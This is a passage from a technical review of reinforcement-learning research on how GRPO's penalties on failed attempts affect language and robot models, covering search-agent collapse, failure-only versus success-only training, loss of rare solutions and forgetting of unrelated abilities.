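Search agents can fail much more abruptly. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. With ordinary GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards fell to zero.

The likelihood of correct attempts began to fall before the reward did, so it gave an earlier warning. It stayed nearly constant at first while rewards rose, then fell slowly between about steps 60 and 120 as rewards continued to rise. It then dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly, rewards began to fall, and training collapsed. The number of valid searches and the length of attempts barely changed before the collapse, so neither would have revealed the problem.

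By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct search, which Deng and colleagues defined as one that retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. For example, two attempts to answer who won Australia's 2015 National Rugby League grand final both searched for the winner and found the right article. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and earned the reward. The other answered "North Queensland", which the exact-match scoring marked as wrong, so training penalized its correct search along with its answer.

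The likelihood of the model's first action, which usually contains the first search, also fell faster than that of its second. It started out higher and dropped below the second action's around step 110. This is consistent with damage to a shared step, but the measurement doesn't separate good searches from bad ones, so the model could also have been using more varied wording for equally good searches. That explanation became less plausible later in training, when some attempts contained long passages of nonsense.

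This study's theorem extends the earlier one from single answers to attempts with several turns. As before, a correct action can become less likely when failed attempts have similar hidden states. It can also become less likely when the failed attempts have low likelihood, because their prediction errors are then larger and affect the update more.

Tool use makes both conditions more common. Attempts often share the same first search. The text a search engine returns also differs from what the model would have written, which makes the model's next-word predictions less confident. In tests on 50 questions, likelihood fell further with each additional round of search. This decline can reinforce itself, because failed attempts have a larger effect on the next update once their likelihood has fallen.

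Deng and colleagues measured this by applying single updates at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, correct answers became less likely on more than half of the questions. The penalties are the most plausible cause, because rewarding correct answers would, to first order, make them more likely. However, an overly large update could also make them less likely, and this experiment, unlike the earlier single-update ones, had no comparison without penalties.

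### A fix that keeps the penalties

Their fix, called LLDS, adds a cost when good actions become less likely. It covers every action in attempts with a positive or zero advantage. For each token $k$ in an action, let $\Delta_k$ be the fall in its log-probability since the model generated the attempt. If the action as a whole has become less likely, so that $\sum_k \Delta_k > 0$, training adds a cost proportional to

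$$\lambda \sum_k \max(0, \Delta_k)$$

For instance, if the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the action's log-probability falls by 0.3 overall, and the two decreases add up to 0.4. If the middle token gains 0.5 instead, the action becomes more likely and there is no penalty.

A three-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 200 with $\lambda = 0$ and around step 220 with $\lambda = 0.01$, but was still stable at step 500 with $\lambda = 0.2$. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks.

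| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from an earlier study's best checkpoints before collapse, so some of the gain may reflect longer training. For the smaller base model, a second change weakened the protection of final answers to encourage more searches, and accuracy rose to 44.0%. The paper's headline improvement of 45.2% is for this combined version, but the relative gain calculated from its scores is 41%.

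LLDS opposes falls in the likelihood of good actions, whatever the cause, and leaves the penalties in place. Its success is therefore strong evidence that these falls contribute to the collapse, but weaker evidence that penalties cause them. Deng and colleagues also discuss earlier explanations, including small differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them. LLDS might counteract those too.

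They also note that PPO is comparatively stable on the same kind of task, even though it penalizes failures as well, so penalties alone don't make collapse inevitable. PPO may be more stable because its token-level advantages could protect a correct search within a failed trajectory, but it also differs from GRPO in other ways.

### Penalties on attempts to recover

When a robot drops a hammer and runs out of time trying to pick it up again, GRPO penalizes the recovery attempt as heavily as the drop. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask when training can leave out the later penalties without changing what the robot learns on average.

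Let $R$ be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $S$ be the sum of the gradients of the log-probabilities of all actions after some moment, and let $h$ be everything that has happened up to then. For on-policy samples, the average of $S$ given $h$ is zero. Splitting that average into successes and failures gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(1-R)\,S \mid h] = -\,\mathbb{E}[R\,S \mid h]$$

The left side is the average contribution of later actions in failed attempts, before multiplication by the penalty. The expectation on the right measures how much the chance of success still depends on the robot's choices. If that expectation is zero, dropping the later penalties leaves the expected gradient unchanged and doesn't increase the variance of the gradient estimate. The result applies before clipping, and the cut-off must depend only on events up to that moment.

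In the simplest case, a robot's hammer has rolled out of reach and failure is certain. Every possible continuation then gets the same penalty, so the training updates cancel on average. Penalizing these attempts to recover adds noise to training, but it doesn't systematically teach the robot to stop trying.

If recovery is still possible, the penalties carry information about which attempts work. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which only the last action affects the outcome, and it succeeds 1% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5, leaving out the penalty on that action halves the expected gradient.

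In practice, nobody knows exactly when recovery stops depending on the robot's actions. Martingale GRPO uses a separate vision-language model to watch the whole video of a failed attempt and find the last visible error that the robot didn't recover from. Training keeps the penalties up to that error and drops the later ones. On test videos of failed attempts, the model's cut-off was within one block of 25 control steps of the reference annotation 91.8% of the time. But because the model uses later events to choose the cut-off, dropping the penalties after it is no longer guaranteed to leave the expected gradient unchanged.

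Across seven simulated tasks, the targeted method averaged 68.6% success after 40 updates, compared with 65.0% for ordinary GRPO. The gain was 6.0 points in scenes that weren't used for training and 1.2 points in those that were. On two of the tasks, Zhao and colleagues also tried simpler ways of reducing the penalties. Uniform scaling reduced the penalty equally for every action in a failed attempt, keeping the same total penalty as the targeted method (49% for the hammer task and 33% for handing over an object). Random cut-offs were drawn from the same distribution as the targeted ones, regardless of what happened in the video.

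| Penalties on failed attempts | Hammer | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 74.2% | 34.8% |
| Uniformly reduced | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Dropped after a random point | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Dropped after the last unrecovered error | 81.3% | 43.8% |

This comparison separates the amount of penalty from its placement, which TACA's ablations don't do. Reducing all penalties equally produced half of the targeted method's improvement on the hammer task and about two thirds on the handover task, leaving the targeted method just over three points ahead on each. With 256 test episodes per result, that lead is about one standard error or less if the episodes are independent, so the benefit of targeting is uncertain. The comparison also measures task success, and a better test of recovery skill would start robots just after they had dropped something and count how often they recovered.

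### Useless actions in failed attempts

Not penalizing failed attempts has a drawback, because they contain many actions that a model should avoid. In *ProAS*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on WebShop and on ALFWorld's household tasks. For each task, they built a graph of the states and actions that lead to success, and they checked every attempt against it. They counted an action as progress if it matched a valid step in the graph and led to a useful state that the agent hadn't visited before. Of the actions that made no progress, 93.1% on ALFWorld and 76.1% on WebShop were in failed attempts.

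Successful attempts were far from clean either. About 40% of their actions were unreasonable, and GRPO rewarded these as much as the useful ones.

In successful attempts, ProAS withholds the reward from unreasonable actions. In failed ones, it makes each action's penalty proportional to the number of actions without progress from that point on, but keeps the average penalty about the same. An early wrong turn that leads to forty wasted steps therefore gets a much larger penalty than the last wasted step. The evidence for this rule includes an experiment on one failed attempt, in which Ding and colleagues blocked a single action and sampled 50 new continuations. Blocking an action with a count of 47 led to success 24% of the time, while blocking one with a count of 4 never did.

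They tested different combinations on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with three training seeds for each:

| Rewards in successful attempts | Penalties in failed attempts | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | Equal | 70.3% | 57.0% |
| All actions | Proportional to later wasted actions | 71.6% | 63.8% |
| Reasonable actions only | Equal | 83.3% | 64.6% |
| Reasonable actions only | None for reasonable actions | 72.9% | 63.8% |
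| Reasonable actions only | Proportional to later wasted actions | 87.0% | 64.6% |

On ALFWorld, exempting reasonable actions in failed trajectories from penalties lowered success by more than ten points compared with penalizing every action equally. This is evidence against the simplest way to protect steps that appear in both failed and successful trajectories, which is to exempt every valid step.

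This is probably because a valid action can still be useless. In the pump example, searching the catalogue again after finding the part number is valid but wastes a turn. If training never penalizes such steps in failed attempts, it does little to stop the model from repeating them. Ding and colleagues didn't test exempting only actions that advance the task, which would be closer to sparing the correct search and tool call. They also didn't measure whether ordinary penalties had made valid actions less likely.

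Most of ProAS's gain on ALFWorld came from changing the rewards. Changing the penalties added only 1.3 points when all successful actions were still rewarded, and 3.7 points once the rewards had changed. With the changed rewards, it made no difference to the success rate on WebShop. Rewarding bad steps may therefore contribute as much to an agent's poor tool use as penalizing good ones.

### Credit for each turn

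Turn-level credit assignment gives each turn in an attempt its own advantage, instead of using one for the whole attempt. One such method, GiGPO, finds states that several attempts reached and compares what happened after each attempt's next action. In the pump example, it could compare all the attempts that had found the part number, so the credit for the search would no longer depend entirely on whether the later arithmetic was correct.

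In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, GiGPO raised the small model's success from 70.3% to 90.1% on ALFWorld and from 57.0% to 64.3% on WebShop. MiGPO, a related method that compares attempts between shared milestones, reached 91.1% on ALFWorld but only 53.6% on WebShop, below ordinary GRPO. Both methods change the credit for successful attempts as well as failed ones, so the gains don't show how much harm the original penalties did.

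Results for search agents are similarly mixed. StepSearch rewards each search for finding documents known to support the answer, while Tree-GRPO branches attempts partway through and compares the branches. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, StepSearch averaged 31.1% with a three-billion-parameter model, no better than GRPO, and Tree-GRPO averaged 42.4%. LLDS reached 44.1% with the instruct version of the same model, even though it still gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage.

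## Experiments that train on successes alone or failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained models on only their own failed attempts or only their own successful ones, to separate the effects of penalties and rewards. Failure-only training should be the worst case for shared steps, because when a penalty makes a correct step less likely, no reward makes it more likely again.

### Failure-only training in mathematics

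The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight attempts at each. The failure-only run gave each failed attempt an advantage of −1, the success-only run gave each success an advantage of +1, and neither used the remaining attempts. Zhu and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each test problem and compared these runs with PPO and GRPO, which use both successes and failures.

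| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |

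Failure-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO, without rewarding correct answers. It also left pass@256 unchanged, so the model could still solve as many problems as before when given 256 attempts. Success-only training lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, and on MATH the model did worse than its untrained version with as few as four samples per problem. The MATH results are the strongest evidence, because AIME 2025 and AMC23 are small competitions in which one problem is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

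The model's entropy on test problems followed the same pattern, staying close to the untrained model's level during failure-only training and dropping quickly during success-only training. PPO and GRPO fell in between.

Zhu and colleagues also trained and tested a second model, Qwen3-4B, with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode switched off. With thinking on, the model solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one attempt. With thinking off, it reached 94.0% after failure-only training and 93.9% after GRPO. Success-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. In the published version, Zhu and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that failure-only training consistently improves on the starting models for $k$ up to 256.

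These results suggest that penalizing failed attempts doesn't severely damage the correct steps in them. Smaller losses could go undetected, because the tests score only final answers, and a model that loses one correct method may still reach the answer by another. Lin and colleagues warn that methods that put more weight on penalties may suppress what correct and incorrect answers have in common.

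Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline noticeably when they continued failure-only training for hundreds of updates. Adding back rewards for successes at a tenth of their usual weight prevented the decline, and this weighted version scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH. The small reward apparently did not much narrow the range of problems the model could solve.

### The same average update, with different noise

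In theory, the two kinds of training should do the same thing on average. Let $R$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $s$ be the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. For fresh samples the average of $s$ is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[-(1-R)\,s] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R\,s] - \mathbb{E}[s] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R\,s]$$

The left side is the average failure-only update, and the right side is the average success-only update. But individual updates are very different. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 50% of the time, a rare correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time. If each answer is one option in a softmax and the step size is 1, a single draw changes the rare correct answer's logit as follows.

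| Answer drawn | Chance of drawing it | Change under success-only training | Change under failure-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average | | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Success-only training lowers the rare answer's probability each time the model samples the common one, and raises it in large jumps on the few occasions when the model samples the rare one. After an unlucky series of samples, the rare answer can become too improbable to come up again. Failure-only training raises the rare answer's logit a little with every update. This would explain why models lost the ability to solve some problems under success-only training but not under failure-only training.

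The equality is only approximate in real runs, which take several updates from each batch, clip them and average over the length of each attempt. Even so, removing the penalties from on-policy training mostly changes how noisy the updates are, so a success-only run isn't simply GRPO with a harmful part of the update removed.

### Tasks the model rarely solves

Because of this noise, failure-only training should struggle when the success rate is low. If all attempts have gradients of similar length, the average squared size of an update is proportional to the success rate $p$ in success-only training and to $1-p$ in failure-only training. The useful signal is the same in both, so by this measure failure-only training is $(1-p)/p$ times as noisy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a success rate of 63.2% on MATH, which makes the ratio about 0.6. At a success rate of 1.5%, the ratio is about 66, and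 the signal from failures is very hard to detect.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested such cases by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on either mathematics problems or SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. The runs that used both successful and failed attempts followed DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in probability and filters out groups in which every attempt gets the same score. The other runs used the same settings but trained on only the successes or only the failures.

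| Model and benchmark | Before training | Failures only | Successes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 68.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 1.5% | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 38.6% | 34.2% | 43.3% | 49.1% |

Failure-only training taught neither model to solve the puzzles, while success-only training got roughly 60% of the way to the full method's score. The models needed to learn which of many unlikely answers was right, and penalizing one wrong answer gives almost no information about that. The penalty mostly moves probability to answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and on these puzzles those are usually wrong too.

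Wu and colleagues conclude that failure-only training works when a model is already strong at a task, as measured by its pass@k before training. They count Llama as weak at mathematics, but failure-only training did slightly better than success-only training for Llama on mathematics. Before training, Llama could solve about a third of MATH500 and under 1% of SynLogic, so the starting success rate fits the results better than dividing tasks into strong and weak.

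Failure-only training lowered both models' scores by about four points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks that the puzzle training didn't include. Wu and colleagues also ran entropy minimization, which makes a model more confident in its own samples and doesn't penalize failure. This lowered the score by 7.7 points for Qwen and 3.8 points for Llama. Training without a useful signal can evidently do this kind of harm without penalties, so the drop from failure-only training may not be due to penalties.

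### Models that need both

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and got a different result on each:

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** improved with either successes or failures alone, but less than with both. Failure-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 without exceeding it.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's answers, got worse with either kind alone, and kept getting worse as training continued. The failure-only version did better on validation problems than the success-only version.
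- **Qwen3-8B-Base** learned from successes alone to guess the answer without reasoning. With failures alone, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress and it eventually produced garbled text.

The garbled text is the clearest case of failure-only training damaging a basic ability, since every attempt involves writing readable text. Tang and colleagues attribute it to repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones appear. Their training was also more off-policy than Zhu and colleagues', with 16 mini-batches per batch instead of four. The theory predicts that penalties are more dangerous when training is more off-policy, but the two studies also used different models and training problems.

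Training can also become off-policy by accident, because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widened this gap and heavier penalties widened it further. Penalties could therefore gradually make training off-policy even when it is meant to be on-policy.

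In experiments that kept both rewards and penalties but varied their balance, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored highest on validation problems when rewards had half the weight of penalties. Heavier rewards sped up learning on the training problems but reduced the variety of answers. Penalties that were too heavy slowed learning. The ratio mattered much more than the absolute weights, so doubling the reward weight had a similar effect to halving the penalty weight.

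### How much penalties shape the update

Rewards and penalties have equal total weight in a GRPO group, but they don't contribute equally to the direction of the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) computes separate gradients from failed and successful attempts and compares each with the full gradient. For each layer, it finds the 128 input directions along which each gradient is strongest, then measures the average angle between that gradient's set of directions and the full gradient's set. The angle is 0° if the sets are identical and 90° if they are completely unrelated.

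The gradient from failures was closer in direction to the full gradient (28.0° away) than the gradient from successes was (40.5° away), even though it was smaller. Its length was 92% of the full gradient's, compared with 122% for successes. The paper concludes that learning depends more on correcting errors than on reinforcing good attempts.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, because the angle ignores sign. A gradient and its opposite have the same main directions, so the angle between them is zero. The result shows that penalties act along much the same directions as the full update, but the model may not be moving the way the penalties push. In the signed test described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the penalties in GRPO pointed away from the model's final answers.

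Damage depends on the gradients of the abilities at risk, so the small angle also isn't evidence of damage. It does suggest that weakening or clipping the penalties would change the direction of training substantially, as well as its speed. In the same analysis, reusing old samples with clipping turned the update by 47.4° relative to a single on-policy update and left its length almost unchanged.

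### Rare correct solutions that the group misses

GRPO's pass@256 on MATH fell from 96.9% to 95.5% in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, even though GRPO penalizes failed attempts. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) attributes such losses to the small number of attempts at each prompt. If those attempts include both successes and failures but not a rare correct solution, the update reinforces the common solutions and makes the rare one less likely.

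Let $\mu$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $\tau$ the chance that it uses the rare correct solution. In a group of $N$ attempts, the probability of an update that misses the rare solution is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the rare solution. The other two terms subtract the chances that every attempt finds a common solution and that every attempt fails, because those groups produce no update. In the example with a 10% rare answer, $\mu = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The table shows the result next to the average scores that Plyusov and colleagues measured on six mathematics benchmarks after training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

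| Attempts per prompt | Chance of missing the rare answer (example) | Measured pass@1 | Measured pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 57% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 43% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 19% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 3% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

The untrained model had a pass@256 of 70.5%. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution, so groups of intermediate size carry the most risk. Groups of eight, a common choice, did worst in the measurements. In the example, the risk peaks at four only because the rare answer isn't very rare. With a smaller $\tau$, the peak moves to larger groups.

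In this example, the rewards make the rare answer less likely. Suppose a group contains five common correct answers and three wrong ones. For small steps, each unit of reward lowers the rare answer's log-probability by 0.18, while each unit of penalty raises it by 0.08. GRPO gives rewards and penalties the same total weight, so the rare answer loses probability overall, but it would lose more without the penalties.

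Plyusov and colleagues' remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-\hat p)^\gamma$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeeded and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. With 6 of 8 correct, this halves the penalty on each failure from −1.73 to −0.87, but with 2 of 8 correct it reduces the penalty only from −0.58 to −0.50. The positive advantages on successes shrink by the same factors. With groups of eight, average pass@256 in mathematics rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. Lowering the learning rate instead, to match the smaller average advantage, raised pass@256 to 69.2%, so smaller updates alone could account for most of the pass@256 gain.

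Missed alternatives can't fully explain the decline in pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models to navigate mazes and accepted only one path for each maze, so there were no rare alternatives to lose. Pass@k still fell under GRPO, so training on some mazes must have made the models worse at others.

### Problems lost while learning others

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) studied this effect between mathematics problems in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* and called it "negative interference". "Negative" describes the effect on the other problems, which either a reward or a penalty can cause. To first order, rewarding one solution makes another less likely if the dot product of their gradients is negative, and penalizing it does so if the dot product is positive.

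Nguyen and colleagues tracked the effect by collecting four answers from the untrained model to each training problem and following the likelihood of the correct ones during ordinary reinforcement learning. The likelihood fell steadily. Average pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving, but pass@256 dropped below the untrained model's after about 300 steps and continued to fall. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger falls in likelihood went together with larger falls in pass@128, which suggests that the model had not merely changed its wording.

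One easily identified loss was the use of code. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems at first, and the model gradually stopped using code. But code had been more accurate on Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning. GRPO raised the seven-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on Minerva from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%.

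Training could have caused this by rewarding the successes in ordinary language or by penalizing the failures in code, and the experiment doesn't show which. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to on-policy sampling, which keeps reinforcing solutions that were already likely. Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and adds a penalty for forgetting what the untrained model could do. It raised the larger model's pass@256 on Minerva to 71.7%, with a pass@1 of 30.4%. Leaving out the easy problems removes many rewards as well as GRPO's heaviest penalties, so this gain doesn't show whether the rewards or the penalties caused the loss.

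### Scores outside mathematics and logic

Zhu and colleagues tested only mathematics, and Wu and colleagues tested only mathematics and logic, so neither experiment shows whether penalties damage an unrelated ability such as translation. The four-way comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is more useful here because it includes unrelated benchmarks.

Plyusov and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on instruction following, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. For Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with groups of eight raised average pass@1 on these tests from 9.3% to 17.1% but lowered pass@256 from 70.7% to 55.9%. The model was more often right on a single attempt at tasks outside its training, but it lost many correct answers that it could previously find with enough attempts. F-GRPO raised pass@256 to 63.3%, compared with 57.9% for the lower learning rate, so smaller updates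 explain much less of the gain here than in mathematics. Because F-GRPO weakens rewards and penalties together, the share of the drop in pass@256 caused by penalties is unknown.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that penalties aren't especially harmful to abilities outside mathematics. They trained three models on mathematics with Zhu and colleagues' weighted method, which reduces rewards to a tenth, and tested them on science questions and programming. All three scored 0.7 to 1.6 points higher on both tests than with DAPO, so the results give no reason to think that the heavier emphasis on penalties did extra harm. However, they chose checkpoints by their average score on the same benchmarks. The comparison also leaves out the models' scores before training, so it can't show whether both methods did some harm.

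## Experiments that measure abilities unrelated to the training task

Shenfeld and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether penalties damage unrelated abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions, using four objectives that differed in where the answers came from and whether training penalized wrong ones.

| Source of answers | No penalties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
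| The model itself (on-policy) | 1–0 REINFORCE, which rewards correct answers and ignores wrong ones | GRPO |
| Other models (offline) | SFT on correct answers from GPT-4o | SimPO, which makes those answers more likely relative to wrong ones |

How much the models' scores fell on the six unrelated benchmarks depended on where the training answers came from. Models trained with GRPO or 1–0 REINFORCE retained more of their earlier abilities, while those trained with SimPO lost about as much as those trained with SFT. Adding penalties made little visible difference in either row of the table.

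The comparison accounts for differences in how much each model learned. For each objective, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with many different settings, plotted benchmark scores against chemistry accuracy, and fitted a curve to the runs within two points of the best trade-off. The curves therefore show how little models forget under each objective with well-chosen settings, but not whether penalties make bad runs more common.

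### Penalties on the model's own answers

Theory predicts that GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE should behave alike, because a baseline doesn't change the direction of the average on-policy update. Shenfeld and colleagues used the Dr. GRPO loss, which skips the division by the standard deviation, so the size is easy to work out too. For a group of $G$ fresh attempts with rewards $r_i$, mean reward $\bar r$ and log-probability gradients $s_i$,

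$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,s_i\Big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{G}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[r\,s]$$

Their groups each had 64 attempts, so the average update with penalties was 98.4% of the average update without them. The two methods differed mainly in how noisy the individual updates were.

Penalties could still do harm through that noise, or in runs that keep training on old attempts after the model has changed, where theory predicts the most damage. The runs in these experiments used each batch only once or twice, so the attempts had little time to become outdated. Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study online training on off-policy samples, although it is common in practice.

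### Penalties on other models' answers

The offline half of the comparison does include off-policy penalties, but of a mild kind. For a correct answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$, the SimPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Differentiating it shows that the push on both answers has a weight of $\sigma(1-d)$, where $d$ is the difference between their log-probabilities. The weight is 0.73 when the two answers are equally likely and 0.018 when $d$ is 5. The penalty therefore almost stops once the correct answer is clearly more likely.

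Unlike SimPO's penalty, a plain penalty on a fixed set of wrong answers doesn't weaken as training proceeds. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a plain penalty and found it too unstable to use, which fits the theory that penalties on old failures stay at full strength. So we can't use SimPO's result to estimate how much a plain off-policy penalty would damage unrelated abilities.

The four-way comparison also covers only one task and one small model. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared GRPO with SFT on mathematics and tool use and found the same advantage for reinforcement learning, but they did not compare training with and without penalties on those tasks. Their runs with 7- and 14-billion-parameter language models used only SFT.

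### A second comparison without penalties

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that also removes penalties, though they don't describe it that way. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks.

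One experiment tested whether GRPO's advantages explain why it forgets so little by replacing it with REINFORCE without an advantage estimate. Correct answers earned 1 and incorrect answers 0, so this version multiplied the gradient of every failed attempt by zero, and the reward produced no negative updates. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

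| Model and training task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
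| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO penalizes failed trajectories, but it did not reduce unrelated abilities more than training without penalties did. After training on IFEval, both models lost more of these abilities without penalties, even though they had learned less. On Countdown, Llama gained eight times as much with GRPO as with REINFORCE, and its unrelated abilities did not decline.

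GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the updates and the weight of each question, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the penalties. The comparison also doesn't match the runs for improvement on the training task, but this mismatch should make GRPO look worse, since a model that learns more usually changes more.

A KL penalty could have masked damage from the negative updates. Chen and colleagues tested this by running GRPO with and without the penalty. The trade-off between gains on the training task and drops on other tasks was similar in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their GRPO runs with language models.

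### Severe forgetting without any penalties

SFT never penalizes an answer, yet it caused by far the largest drops in the table. Chen and colleagues investigated how much of this came from using outdated or foreign answers. They compared three kinds of SFT, all of which trained only on correct answers:

- **Answers from a larger model**, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, caused severe forgetting.
- **Answers from the starting model** also caused severe forgetting. For instance, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU this way, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.
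- **Answers from the current model, renewed at the start of each epoch**, caused little or no forgetting and reached about the same accuracy on the new task as ordinary SFT, or higher.

The starting model's answers are on-policy for the first update and become less so with each later one. Renewing them once per epoch avoided most of the damage to old abilities, so the samples don't need to be perfectly fresh. This is reassuring for reinforcement learning that reuses attempts for a few updates. But these runs never trained on wrong answers, and in theory, penalizing outdated answers is more dangerous than rewarding them.

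Ordinary conversation declined most. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training. SFT on Countdown reduced this to zero, while GRPO on the same task left it at 42.0%. Qwen's win rate fell from 36.5% to 0.4% with SFT and to 34.6% with GRPO. The model may have learned to treat every message as a puzzle, since two passes through 10,000 number puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it knew about conversation. If so, a little retraining would restore the ability.

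Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another the new task. SFT trained on samples from the target. To cover them, it took probability from the old curve, reducing its overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. Reinforcement learning trained on the model's own samples and moved the new curve toward the target while leaving the old one almost intact. But it began to cause forgetting when the target was farther away, and it caused slightly more forgetting than SFT when the model had only one bell curve to represent everything.

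### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues also looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the starting model and the finetuned model on prompts from the new task. A developer can measure this during training without any data on the old abilities.

Most of this work used a toy problem because it required hundreds of training runs. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. The network then trained further on the digits alone, and the accuracy it lost on clothing was the measure of forgetting. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explains, where an $R^2$ of 1 means all of it.

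| Measured change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model as $P$ | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, finetuned model as $P$ | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared distance between outputs ($L_2$) | 0.56 |
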